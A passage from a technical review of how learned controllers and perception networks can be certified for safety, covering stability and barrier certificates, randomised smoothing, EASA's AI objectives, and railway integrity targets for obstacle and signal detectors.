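at every moment, and so is the sum. Jin and Lavaei rely on a theorem that Megretski and Rantzer published in 1997. Roughly, the loop is stable if every signal that the plant can produce violates the controller's inequality by a clear amount, because no signal can then keep circulating through both. If a controller satisfies several IQCs, the test can combine them, which makes it less conservative.

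For the example grid, the gain constraint certifies controllers with u/x between −0.25 and 0.25. The sector constraint certifies any range strictly between −1.75 and 0.25, which is four times as wide. It accepts u = −1.5x and rejects u = 0.3x. For controllers of the form u = kx, −1.75 and 0.25 are also the exact limits on k, so in this simple case the sector test does not reject any of them unnecessarily.

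Queries cannot prove that a controller stays within a sector, but the operator can force it to. A few lines of conventional code could clamp the learned controller's output to between −1.7x and 0.2x, and the stability proof would then hold whatever the controller computed. The clamp restricts the controller most when x is near zero, and it relies on a correct measurement of x.

### Stability-certified reinforcement learning

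Reinforcement learning trains a controller, known as a policy, by trial and reward. Jin and Lavaei certify every policy whose slopes stay within stated bounds. Their method requires a model of the plant:

ẋ = Ax + Bu + g(x),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, the matrices A and B are known, and g(x) is a nonlinear remainder that satisfies a known IQC. The linear part must settle by itself. If it does not, the engineer first adds a conventional controller. The test then has three steps:

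1. State a lower and an upper bound for each partial derivative of the policy, which is the rate at which one output changes with one input.
2. Use a solver to search for a matrix P that defines an energy function V = xᵀPx, such that dV/dt is below γ|e|² − |x|²/γ for all signals that fit the bounds.
3. If the solver finds one, add up the inequality over time. The result is ‖x‖ ≤ γ‖e‖ for a loop that starts at rest, so the loop has a gain of at most γ.

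The second step is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices that standard software solves efficiently. The program's size depends on the number of states and controls, not on the network's size. According to Jin and Lavaei, earlier IQC analyses needed the network's exact coefficients and quickly became intractable as networks grew.

Bounding each derivative separately matters because a distributed controller receives only some of the measurements. If a generator's controller does not receive a measurement, the corresponding derivative is exactly zero, and a single bound for the whole policy does not use this fact. For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei prove that the test is exact for a somewhat larger class of controllers, in which the response to each input can vary independently, so any conservatism comes from including that larger class.

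They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, four aircraft hold a formation while each measures only its distance from its neighbours. In the second, generators in a standard 39-node model of the New England grid adjust their power to restore the frequency. The objective is to minimise a combination of deviations and control effort.

| | Flight formation | Grid frequency |
|---|---|---|
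| Certified slope, single limit for the policy | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also using which measurements each controller sees | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also using the direction of slopes seen in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Cost with conventional controller | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost with learned controllers | 41.0 | 23.9 |

The learned controllers cut the cost by about 30 per cent in the flight task and 53 per cent in the grid task. Each figure comes from one typical simulated case. The step from 0.4 to 0.6 is an increase of 50 per cent, although Jin and Lavaei describe it as a doubling.

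The highest certified slopes, 2.5 and 1.1, have weaker support than the others because they depend on certain slopes keeping the sign they had during training, which has been observed but not proved. The grid certificate also assumes that voltage angles never differ by more than 60°, so it does not cover a disturbance that pushes them further apart.

During training, Jin and Lavaei shrank the network's weights whenever its slope exceeded the certified limit. Without the limit, the grid policy performed slightly better at first, but after about 500 rounds of training it deteriorated and began to destabilise the system. An outside assessor cannot confirm by querying the network that the supplier kept to the limit. However, the stability proof uses the limit only to compare each state with the equilibrium, so clamping the network's outputs could enforce the part of the limit that the proof relies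 on.

### Later methods use the network's internals

Most later work builds the proof into training, which requires access to the network's weights. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network to imitate an optimal controller for wind turbines that support a small grid's frequency. They enforce stability during training with a matrix inequality that uses the network's weights and a linear model with four state variables.

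That inequality leaves out the disturbance, so it shows that the frequency recovers but not how far it first falls. The frequency limit constrains only the optimal controller that the network imitates. Kamal and colleagues write in their abstract that deviations always stay within the predefined bounds, but in their list of contributions they claim only that deviations stay close to those bounds.

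*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) separates training from proof. After training, a controller goes forward only if it passes a matrix test or an independent regional check; otherwise it returns to training. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together, using guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs because exact verification is hard to scale. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses plants whose equations are unknown. It notes that the data are finite but stability must hold at every state, an obstacle that also limits black-box testing.

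### Barrier certificates from samples

A barrier certificate shows that a system stays inside a safe set, such as a range of speeds. It is a function h of the system's state, and its value is negative outside the safe set and at least zero inside. If h(next state) ≥ γh(x) for every safe state x and every disturbance, with γ between 0 and 1, then the next state is also safe.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* describes a way to search for such functions without equations for the plant or the controller. The assessor samples transitions, each consisting of a state and the state one step later, and does not need to know which disturbance occurred. The assessor must be able to measure the full state and start the system anywhere in the safe set, which usually requires a simulator.

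The paper's first method sets h to −1 outside the safe set and fits a polynomial with non-negative coefficients inside it. With m coefficients, it needs

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

transitions. The guarantee has two layers: with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of remaining safe for one step. With both shares at 95 per cent and δ at one in a million, a system with two state variables needs 15,053 transitions.

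Counting exits among the sampled transitions achieves the same result with fewer samples. If every coefficient is zero, h is zero throughout the safe set and the condition holds for any transition that stays inside. No coefficients satisfy the condition for a transition that leaves, so the method issues a certificate exactly when no sampled transition leaves the safe set. Under the zero-failure rule, 5,520 transitions without an exit show that the average probability of leaving is at most 0.0025, so at most 5 per cent of states can have a probability of leaving above 5 per cent. The method's sample size grows with the number of state variables because m doubles with each added variable, although the paper describes the sample size as independent of that number. A seven-variable system needed 114,253 transitions, whereas counting would still need 5,520.

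A second method draws several disturbances for each starting state, which helps when starting states are scarce. The third method uses a function h that is at least 0 inside the safe set and at least 1 outside, and whose expected value rises by at most λ in one step. The probability of leaving the safe set from state x is then at most h(x) + λ. This gives each state its own bound, which counting does not provide.

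On nine mathematical test systems, the first two methods certified the same five, while the third produced bounds for all nine. For the hardest system, the third method's average bound on the probability of staying safe was only 0.49. One of the five certified systems can leave its safe set under some disturbances, although it never did so in a billion simulated transitions. Its certificate is still valid because it allows rare exits, but it would not support a worst-case claim.

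The paper also reports two cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. All three methods certified a conventional controller that kept a car between 20 and 60 km/h. The other case used a learned policy that had to stay 5 to 15 metres behind a car whose speed varied randomly. The first two methods failed even with α₁ and α₂ relaxed to 0.5, while the third gave an average one-step safety probability of at least 0.84.

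### Why longer horizons are harder

In the car-following case λ was 0.061, so no state could have a one-step safety bound above 0.94. Even if that bound held at every step, multiplying it over 50 steps would give a guaranteed probability of staying safe of about 4 per cent. This is a lower bound, and the true probability may be much higher.

The sampled guarantee also does not identify which 5 per cent of states are uncertified, so a loop that settles into a small part of the safe set could spend all its time in those states. The paper proposes applying the guarantee afresh at each step, on the grounds that a state's safety does not depend on how often the system visits it, but this does not rule out such a loop.

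Other methods certify longer horizons from samples, but according to the paper they typically require constants known in advance, such as a Lipschitz bound on the dynamics. An assessor who can simulate complete runs can more simply count the runs that fail, as *CORE-RL* does. The resulting bound covers the whole run, but only for starting states and disturbances drawn the same way as in the simulation.

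### Smoothed policies

Randomised smoothing also extends to complete runs. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the policy's observations at every step and records the total reward from each of many runs. It uses these totals to calculate a lower bound on the expected reward when an attacker changes the observations by a total L2 norm of up to B.

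If a run earns 1 for staying within safe limits and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of a safe run. Suppose sampled runs show that the smoothed policy's failure probability is at most 0.001. Under an attack with budget B = σ, this bound rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) + 1), or about 0.018. An attack of this size spread evenly over 100 steps shifts the observations by only 0.1σ at each step.

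*CROP* (2021) also bounds percentiles of the reward, which are more informative than the mean when a few runs go very badly. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses optimisation to find the lower bound on the mean reward directly. Smoothing requires a way to run the plant repeatedly, but not its equations. The deployed controller must keep using the noise. The certificate covers altered observations, but not a plant that behaves differently from the one in the sampled runs.

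## What aviation certification asks for

Aviation authorities start from the harm a failure could do to an aircraft and its occupants, then work back to what the supplier must show about each component. A robustness certificate helps only if it meets one of these requirements, most of which date from a time when people wrote every rule the software followed.

### From severity to assurance level

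Engineers first list the failure conditions of a function, such as a collision-avoidance system turning the aircraft towards another, and grade each by its effect. AMC 25.1309, the official guidance for large aeroplanes, sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade. ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, links the grades to development assurance levels (DALs).

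| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

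The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is based on accident records and an assumed round number of failure conditions. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. The guidance therefore allows one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. It assumes that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allots each a hundredth of the total. The target applies to one failure condition of a whole aircraft, to which several components may contribute. Levy and Perl apply the same number to a single camera in a car.

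Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure their failure rates and combine them. A fault in conventional software is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same circumstances recur. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), which sets out what the agency expects to require of learned systems, explains that safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. For a program, the probability calculation counts only the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs it. Confidence in the program itself comes from developing it rigorously. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A, tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

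Such tests reveal little about a neural network. A simple layered network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run almost all of its code, even if the weights are bad.

EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below. It cites limited experience with its guidance and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. A learned component might still serve in a function whose failure could be catastrophic, because ARP4754 lets designers pair a level C component with an independent one at level A. EASA does not allow the level to be reduced this way between items within a learned component, so splitting a network in two would not lower the level of either part.

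### Failure rates for learned components

EASA wants suppliers of AI components to choose performance metrics that yield an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to the safety assessment, which is a departure from the practice for conventional software. Bounds on the probability of failure obtained by sampling can provide these numbers.

The probabilities are hard to demonstrate even at level C. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at 99 per cent confidence takes about 460,000 representative hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take about eighteen months to accumulate them. The target for catastrophic failures would take ten thousand times as long.

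The target per decision is even stricter. If a detector makes one decision per second and a single wrong one is enough to cause a major failure condition, at most 2.8 in a billion decisions may be wrong. Projects usually set much looser targets. Those in *MLEAP*, the research project for EASA, were a 10 per cent word error rate for transcribing air traffic controllers' speech and 95 per cent accuracy for finding damage on aircraft. With error rates like these, a function can meet a target per flight hour only if other parts of the system, or people, catch nearly all the errors that could lead to a failure condition.

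Under existing guidance, engineers should allow for uncertain failure rates in a way that does not compromise safety, and EASA keeps this rule for learned components. An upper confidence bound, such as the exact binomial bound, meets the rule, but an estimate without such a bound, like RoMA's, does not.

### Generalisation bounds: LM-04 and LM-14

EASA organises its objectives around a "W-shaped" process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) traces it to an earlier project by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through verification. The W adds steps for managing data, training the model and checking what it has learned. Objectives with the prefix LM concern learning, and those with IMP concern the implementation that runs on the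 aircraft.

Objective LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's error rate during development and its expected error rate in service. A bound states that G is below some tolerance t with probability at least 1 − α. (EASA writes ε for t and δ for α.) Its example is

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/α)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the chosen type of model can fit.

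For a network with d equal to one million and ten million training examples, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.55. A network with a 1 per cent error rate in training could then be wrong 56 per cent of the time in service. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would require about 124 billion examples. EASA says that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. According to *MLEAP*, some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better score may do worse on new data.

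As a substitute, EASA points to bounds calculated during testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a finished network needs about 23,000 fresh test examples for a tolerance of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. But the examples must reflect the operational profile, and the supplier cannot keep reusing them. EASA notes that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

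Under LM-14, the applicant should verify the bound using the test data. This check reveals little if the bound is loose, since almost any usable network would pass if the bound allowed a 56 per cent error rate. Even a tight bound supports only a claim about average performance.

### Stability and robustness: LM-11 to LM-13

Under LM-12, the applicant should verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD. The tests should apply expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, to ordinary cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. EASA sets no ε, distance measure or p_max. Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the metrics and acceptable levels, and the size of the perturbations must represent the ODD. In Levy and Perl's scheme, the authority publishes the limits instead.

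A certified margin would be stronger evidence of stability than a few noisy copies of each test image. However, 10,000 certified images would cover only the small regions around them, whereas LM-12 applies to the whole ODD. A Safety Net avoids this coverage problem at its grid points by testing them all, which is possible only with a few inputs.

LM-16 adds a check that the performance tests covered every pair of ODD parameters. If ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, each have five ranges, there are 1,125 pairings to cover, compared with almost 10 million combinations of all ten. Testing by pairs is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as rain, low sun and a wet runway.

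LM-11 concerns the training method. EASA asks how much the result varies when the training data contain noise or wrong labels, or when training starts from different random weights. This variation matters because, among Le and Cao's ten digit-classifying networks, some with almost the same accuracy had very different shares of certifiable images.

Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. The tests should include conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and "adversarial" cases that are not derived from the requirements but might disrupt the component. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof about the region around one clear image does not cover the same scene in fog. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision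 avoidance that found no tool that was both complete and scalable.

EASA also suggests using a formal-methods solver to search for inputs that make the network fail, which the supplier can then add to the training data. The search requires access to the network's weights, and the retrained network must be verified again because its margins may have changed around other inputs.

### Repeating the tests on the deployed model: IMP-09 and IMP-10

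The network installed on an aircraft is seldom identical to the trained network, because engineers convert it to another format, simplify its calculations and compile it for a different processor. If a detector's two highest scores differ by only 0.001, a small change in rounding could reverse the decision. EASA therefore asks for stability tests (IMP-09) and robustness tests (IMP-10) on the "inference model", the version that runs in service.

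Under IMP-06, the applicant should show that the conversion preserved the model's properties, which EASA expects to require specific methods, such as formal ones. Under IMP-07, the applicant should analyse the differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, but this analysis is not needed if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware. Black-box testing suits verification on the target hardware because each query to the finished product also exercises the conversion, the compiler and the processor.

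EASA says that graphics processors need new guidance, partly because their internal scheduling may be non-deterministic. Most of the certificates discussed earlier treat the component as a fixed function, so an assessor should first check that repeating an input gives the same output.

Approval does not automatically carry over to new hardware. If an operator moves an approved model to another processor, EASA wants the IMP-09 and IMP-10 tests repeated but expects the results for the trained model to stay the same. Using the model at a different airport changes the operational design domain (ODD), so LM-12 and LM-13 must be revisited as well.

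### Bought-in models

The closest thing to a black-box component in EASA's paper is a commercial off-the-shelf model, which EASA divides into two categories. A category 1 model still needs converting for the aircraft's hardware, so the buyer normally receives a file containing the weights and could use white-box methods if the licence permits. A category 2 model arrives as an inference model, such as a software library, which the supplier has already verified on a target platform. The buyer may only be able to run it.

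| Objectives | What they cover | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | Description of the architecture | Applies | Applies |
| LM-02 | Requirements for training, including acceptable levels of stability and robustness | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11 | Generalisation bounds, training records, stability of the training method | Supplier's documents; otherwise applies | Supplier's documents; otherwise applies |
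| LM-09, LM-10 | Performance and requirements tests on the trained model | Applies | Does not apply |
| LM-12 to LM-15 | Stability, robustness, check of the bounds, final description | Applies | Does not apply |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Conversion and implementation | Applies | Does not apply |
| IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Verification of the deployed model | Applies | Applies |

Before any of this, the buyer has to compare the model's intended behaviour and ODD with those of the new application (RU-01), check that the model's functions match the requirements (RU-02) and deactivate unused functions (RU-03). Deactivating functions may be difficult in a sealed library unless the supplier provides switches.

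Dropping the LM tests for category 2 leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because IMP-08 to IMP-10 repeat the main ones on the deployed version. But EASA's suggested tests for LM-13 include adversarial cases, while those for IMP-10 list only edge cases, corner cases and inputs from outside the expected distribution. A buyer who followed the suggestions literally could therefore omit adversarial tests, although the paper has a separate assessment of information security.

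There is a similar gap for generalisation bounds. For LM-04, the buyer may rely on a bound in the supplier's documents, but category 2 is exempt from LM-14, under which an applicant would check that bound against test data. IMP-08 still requires the buyer to measure the deployed model's performance, so the buyer has the data to check the bound and would be unwise to skip this step.

LM-02, the objective under which an applicant sets acceptable levels of stability and robustness, no longer applies to either category. The buyer needs to put these levels in the requirements for the learned component instead, which EASA still demands under DA-02, so that the stability tests have a pass mark.

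IMP-06 is harder to satisfy because it requires checking whether conversion changed the trained model's properties, and the buyer of a sealed library has never had the trained model. Only the supplier can compare the two versions or provide the results.

The buyer needs its own test data in addition to documents. EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. If the buyer takes test images from a public collection, the supplier may already have trained on them, which would make the measured error rate too low. Newly recorded images avoid this problem, but they must cover the buyer's ODD and someone has to label them.

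When the supplier's documents are insufficient, the buyer must fully meet the objectives they would have covered. The buyer can calculate a generalisation bound from tests, but cannot reconstruct training curves or show that training is reproducible. A supplier who reveals neither the architecture nor the training history could therefore prevent approval, however well the component performs. EASA's approach thus supports Casper and colleagues' case for access to development records.

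Query-based methods suit the remaining tests well. Suppose an aircraft maker buys a sealed traffic detector. Under IMP-09, it could add random sensor noise to newly recorded images and compute an exact binomial bound on how often the detector's output changes. Under IMP-10, it could do the same with simulated haze. If the maker adds randomised smoothing, it has to verify the smoothed component, not just the purchased library.

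### Rules and standards in preparation

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant must address a certification issue. EASA is also developing formal rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for that rulemaking, takes Issue 02 as the basis for the work, so the objectives in Issue 02 are the best available guide to what the rules may require.

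EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act while maintaining aviation's current level of safety. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that decide or act under human oversight (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual aviation domains. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the second proposal's date, but AVweb still described it as a future step.

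On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Objective numbers such as LM-12 refer to Issue 02, so a buyer who cites one in a contract should also name the issue.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes two changes that could affect learned components. Off-the-shelf models, including large language models, may be acceptable under strict limits on criticality. A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall may also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never below a fixed minimum. The lower level would require less evidence about the component, but qualifying for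 it would require evidence about the whole operation.

Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a first issue limited to supervised learning that stops before deployment, and to level C at most. For air traffic management, the draft allows software levels AL 3 and SWAL 2, which EASA excludes for now. It leaves out information security, so it does not address deliberate attacks.

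The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These positions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its stated error limits, not that every output is right. Under that definition, the supplier needs statistical evidence, and the choice of limits matters as much as the tests.

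The draft has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

The FAA has also issued initial guidance, as Christensen and colleagues note. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. It favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses, and leaves detailed methods to industry standards. It has no list of objectives comparable to EASA's, so a supplier cannot yet tell from it what stability evidence the FAA would accept.

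### Learned functions close to certification

The AI system most likely to be certified first is one that detects other aircraft in camera images. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. Cima and colleagues had used Daedalean's visual traffic detector as their test case, and their report describes the company's visual awareness system as "on a path to certification".

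EASA's later public accounts do not confirm that the certification took place. Its September 2026 conference paper describes AI for assisting aircrew as "being explored" and mentions no certified learned function. Because the paper is a policy overview, this omission is weak evidence that none exists, but the paper also gives no assurance level or test results that another supplier could follow.

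Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that learned components can fit conventional development assurance up to level C for selected applications, including a classifier for runway signs. This work demonstrates a process but does not amount to product approval. They also report that standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

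## What railway and road-vehicle certification asks for

Railways and carmakers share a functional-safety scheme that derives from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. As in aviation, engineers start with the harm and work back to the evidence, in four steps:

1. List the hazards, such as a train moving towards a person on the track.
2. Set a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each hazard, the highest hourly rate that the risk analysis accepts.
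3. Give each function that guards against the hazard a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to match that rate.
4. Develop and check the function with the techniques that the standard lists for its level.

Railways apply the scheme through European standards: EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50129 for the safety case of electronic signalling, and EN 50716 for software. *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI* (Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa) gives the rate for each level and some of the techniques in EN 50128, which EN 50716 has since replaced. The table adds the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the upper end of each range under the zero-failure rule.

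| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed (99% confidence) | Dynamic software analysis in EN 50128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 460 million | Highly recommended |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | Highly recommended |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | Recommended |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | Recommended |

Each rate applies to one function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at the train maker Alstom, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which fits the strict end of the range. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need about 200 years to accumulate that much operating time, or 20 years to meet the lenient end of the range.

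The paper contrasts these rates with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models. At one decision per second, a detector with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour.

### Where the lists of techniques run out

As in aviation, the software standards prescribe methods instead of measured failure rates. EN 50128 highly recommended static analysis, which examines code without running it, at all four levels. For a neural network, static analysis can show that the program multiplying the weights never overruns its memory, but not that the network will recognise a person.

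*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes the same problem with three other rules. Developers must trace each part of the software to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Tests must cover every requirement, but for perception the requirements are often only implicit in the training data. Reviewers must check the design for accuracy and consistency, which they cannot do by reading millions of weights. Testing can replace some of this review, so the review rule is the easiest of the three to meet partly.

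Railway software standards give little guidance on AI. According to Hussain and colleagues, EN 50128 allowed AI without setting special conditions. EN 50716 has an annex on AI, but Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, say that it describes the challenges only in abstract terms. Suppliers must therefore meet the ordinary rules, some of which a learned component cannot satisfy. The Alstom engineers report that railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions.

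As a remedy, Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as "person beside the track, dusk, light rain", each with its own requirement, training data and tests. This also addresses the concern in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) that an average can hide a rare class of situations in which a component performs consistently badly. But each part then needs its own sample. Showing a failure probability of at most 1 per cent takes 459 successful tests, so a thousand parts would take 459,000.

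Even with these measures, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach only basic integrity or perhaps a low SIL, so other parts of the system have to provide the remaining integrity. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a design for slow driverless freight trains in which a voter combines the outputs of three independent two-channel modules. It concludes that such a detector can deserve high confidence despite realistic errors in its neural networks.

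The conclusion depends heavily on the modules' errors being independent. Suppose a train proceeds only if all three modules report a clear track, and each misses 1 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all three modules miss the same obstacle about once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each module's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, that affects all three at once, this happens about once in a thousand.

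### What a driverless train would have to show

A train needs authorisation before it can enter service in the European Union. For any change that significantly affects safety, EU rules also require a common method of risk assessment, which allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. Thomas and Conrad consider each one for obstacle detection:

- **Follow an accepted code of practice.** None exists for safety-critical learned systems.
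- **Match a comparable system already in use.** Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so they are a poor comparison for an open railway.
- **Estimate the risk explicitly.** Published analyses arrive at SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

A human driver is another possible reference, but researchers disagree about how well drivers perform. One simple assumption is an error probability of 10⁻³ per hour, which would set a demanding target for a detector. A 2024 analysis cited by Thomas and Conrad found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility, because they often cannot see an obstacle and react in time. Even a perfect detector would not prevent all the remaining collisions, since a train's stopping distance may exceed the range of any camera.

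The German research project safe.trAIn chose a target failure probability of 1 per cent per demand, meaning per occasion on which the detector is needed. This is the most concrete target for a learned rail component in these sources. Demonstrating it at 99 per cent confidence would take 459 representative encounters without a miss.

The hourly hazard rate then depends on how often obstacles appear. If a train meets one every 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1 per cent of them gives a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 1. On a line where obstacles appear ten times as often, the same detector would give a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, only just reaching the lenient end.

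The target would be far too weak for a signal detector. If a train meets one stop signal per hour and the detector reads 1 per cent of them as "proceed", it creates a hazard every 100 hours on average. The German KI-LOK project, whose simulator linked a signal detector to a train's movements, therefore added a second check. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* describes both a checker that examines the perception system's results while the train is running and a formal analysis of the steering system. An assessor would then have to judge how often the detector and the checker fail together.

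Developers can also make the task easier by limiting what the AI component must handle. The AutomatedTrain project is fitting two prototype trains for driverless shunting without passengers at up to 40 km/h. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain System Components* explains that the signalling system keeps trains apart during this shunting, so the obstacle detector does not have to guard against collisions between trains.

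### What safe.trAIn could and could not demonstrate

The safe.trAIn project, which included the track-detector study by Schnitzer and colleagues, produced an example safety case for a driverless regional train. DIN, the German standards institute, reports in *safe.trAIn* that the project designed the system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field, so its results do not include service experience.

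One safety argument for AI components in trains starts from a list of about 20 known weaknesses of AI, such as biased data and poor robustness. For each weakness, engineers write requirements specific to the train and then collect evidence that the component meets them. The requirements usually need numerical thresholds. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the effect of a weakness on the whole train is not always clear, so experts have to choose these thresholds by judgement.

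The project considered robustness one of the more manageable weaknesses, because suitable tests exist. It could not show that it had dealt with three others:

- **Synthetic data.** The researchers knew of no publication that adequately demonstrates how to rule out problems caused by differences between synthetic and real images.
- **Corner cases.** An assessor needs a way to find them in advance, and the train needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar scenes in service.
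- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to limit the model's uncertainty or monitor it in operation.

In EASA's terms, the tests that safe.trAIn found manageable mostly concern stability, and the corner cases concern robustness. The problem with synthetic data also affects the 1 per cent target, because nobody can arrange hundreds of realistic encounters with people on a working line and many of the tests would have to use simulated images.

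### A certified lower bound and an attacked upper bound

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes bounding a component's true robustness margin from below with the certificate of a Lipschitz network and from above with the distance of a successful attack. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how wide the gap between the bounds would be for a railway camera.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, provide figures for a related task. One of the researchers works at SNCF, the French national railway, but the images show city streets. Their network assigns a class to every pixel, as a detector might do to find the track. The margin of one correctly classified pixel is

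r = score gap / (√2 · L),

and a pixel that the network already gets wrong has a margin of zero. A single perturbation has to change all the pixels at once, and L limits the total change in their scores. The pixels that it flips must therefore satisfy

Σ rᵢ² ≤ ε².

To find the worst case, the assessor sorts the pixels from weakest to strongest and counts how many fit within this budget. With ε = 0.1, a perturbation could flip at most 100 pixels with a margin of 0.01 each, or 10,000 with a margin of 0.001 each. The true worst case may be milder, because some score changes that the formula allows may be impossible with any real input.

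Massena and colleagues compared this certificate with randomised smoothing on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that remain correct under the worst perturbation of size ε.

| ε (L2) | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Randomised smoothing | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
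| 0.17 | Randomised smoothing | 84.8% | 63 s |

The Lipschitz figures come from the whole test set, while the smoothing figures come from only 100 images. The smoothing figures also come from a different network, and smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee. The difference in speed still matters because a train could calculate the Lipschitz certificate in service.

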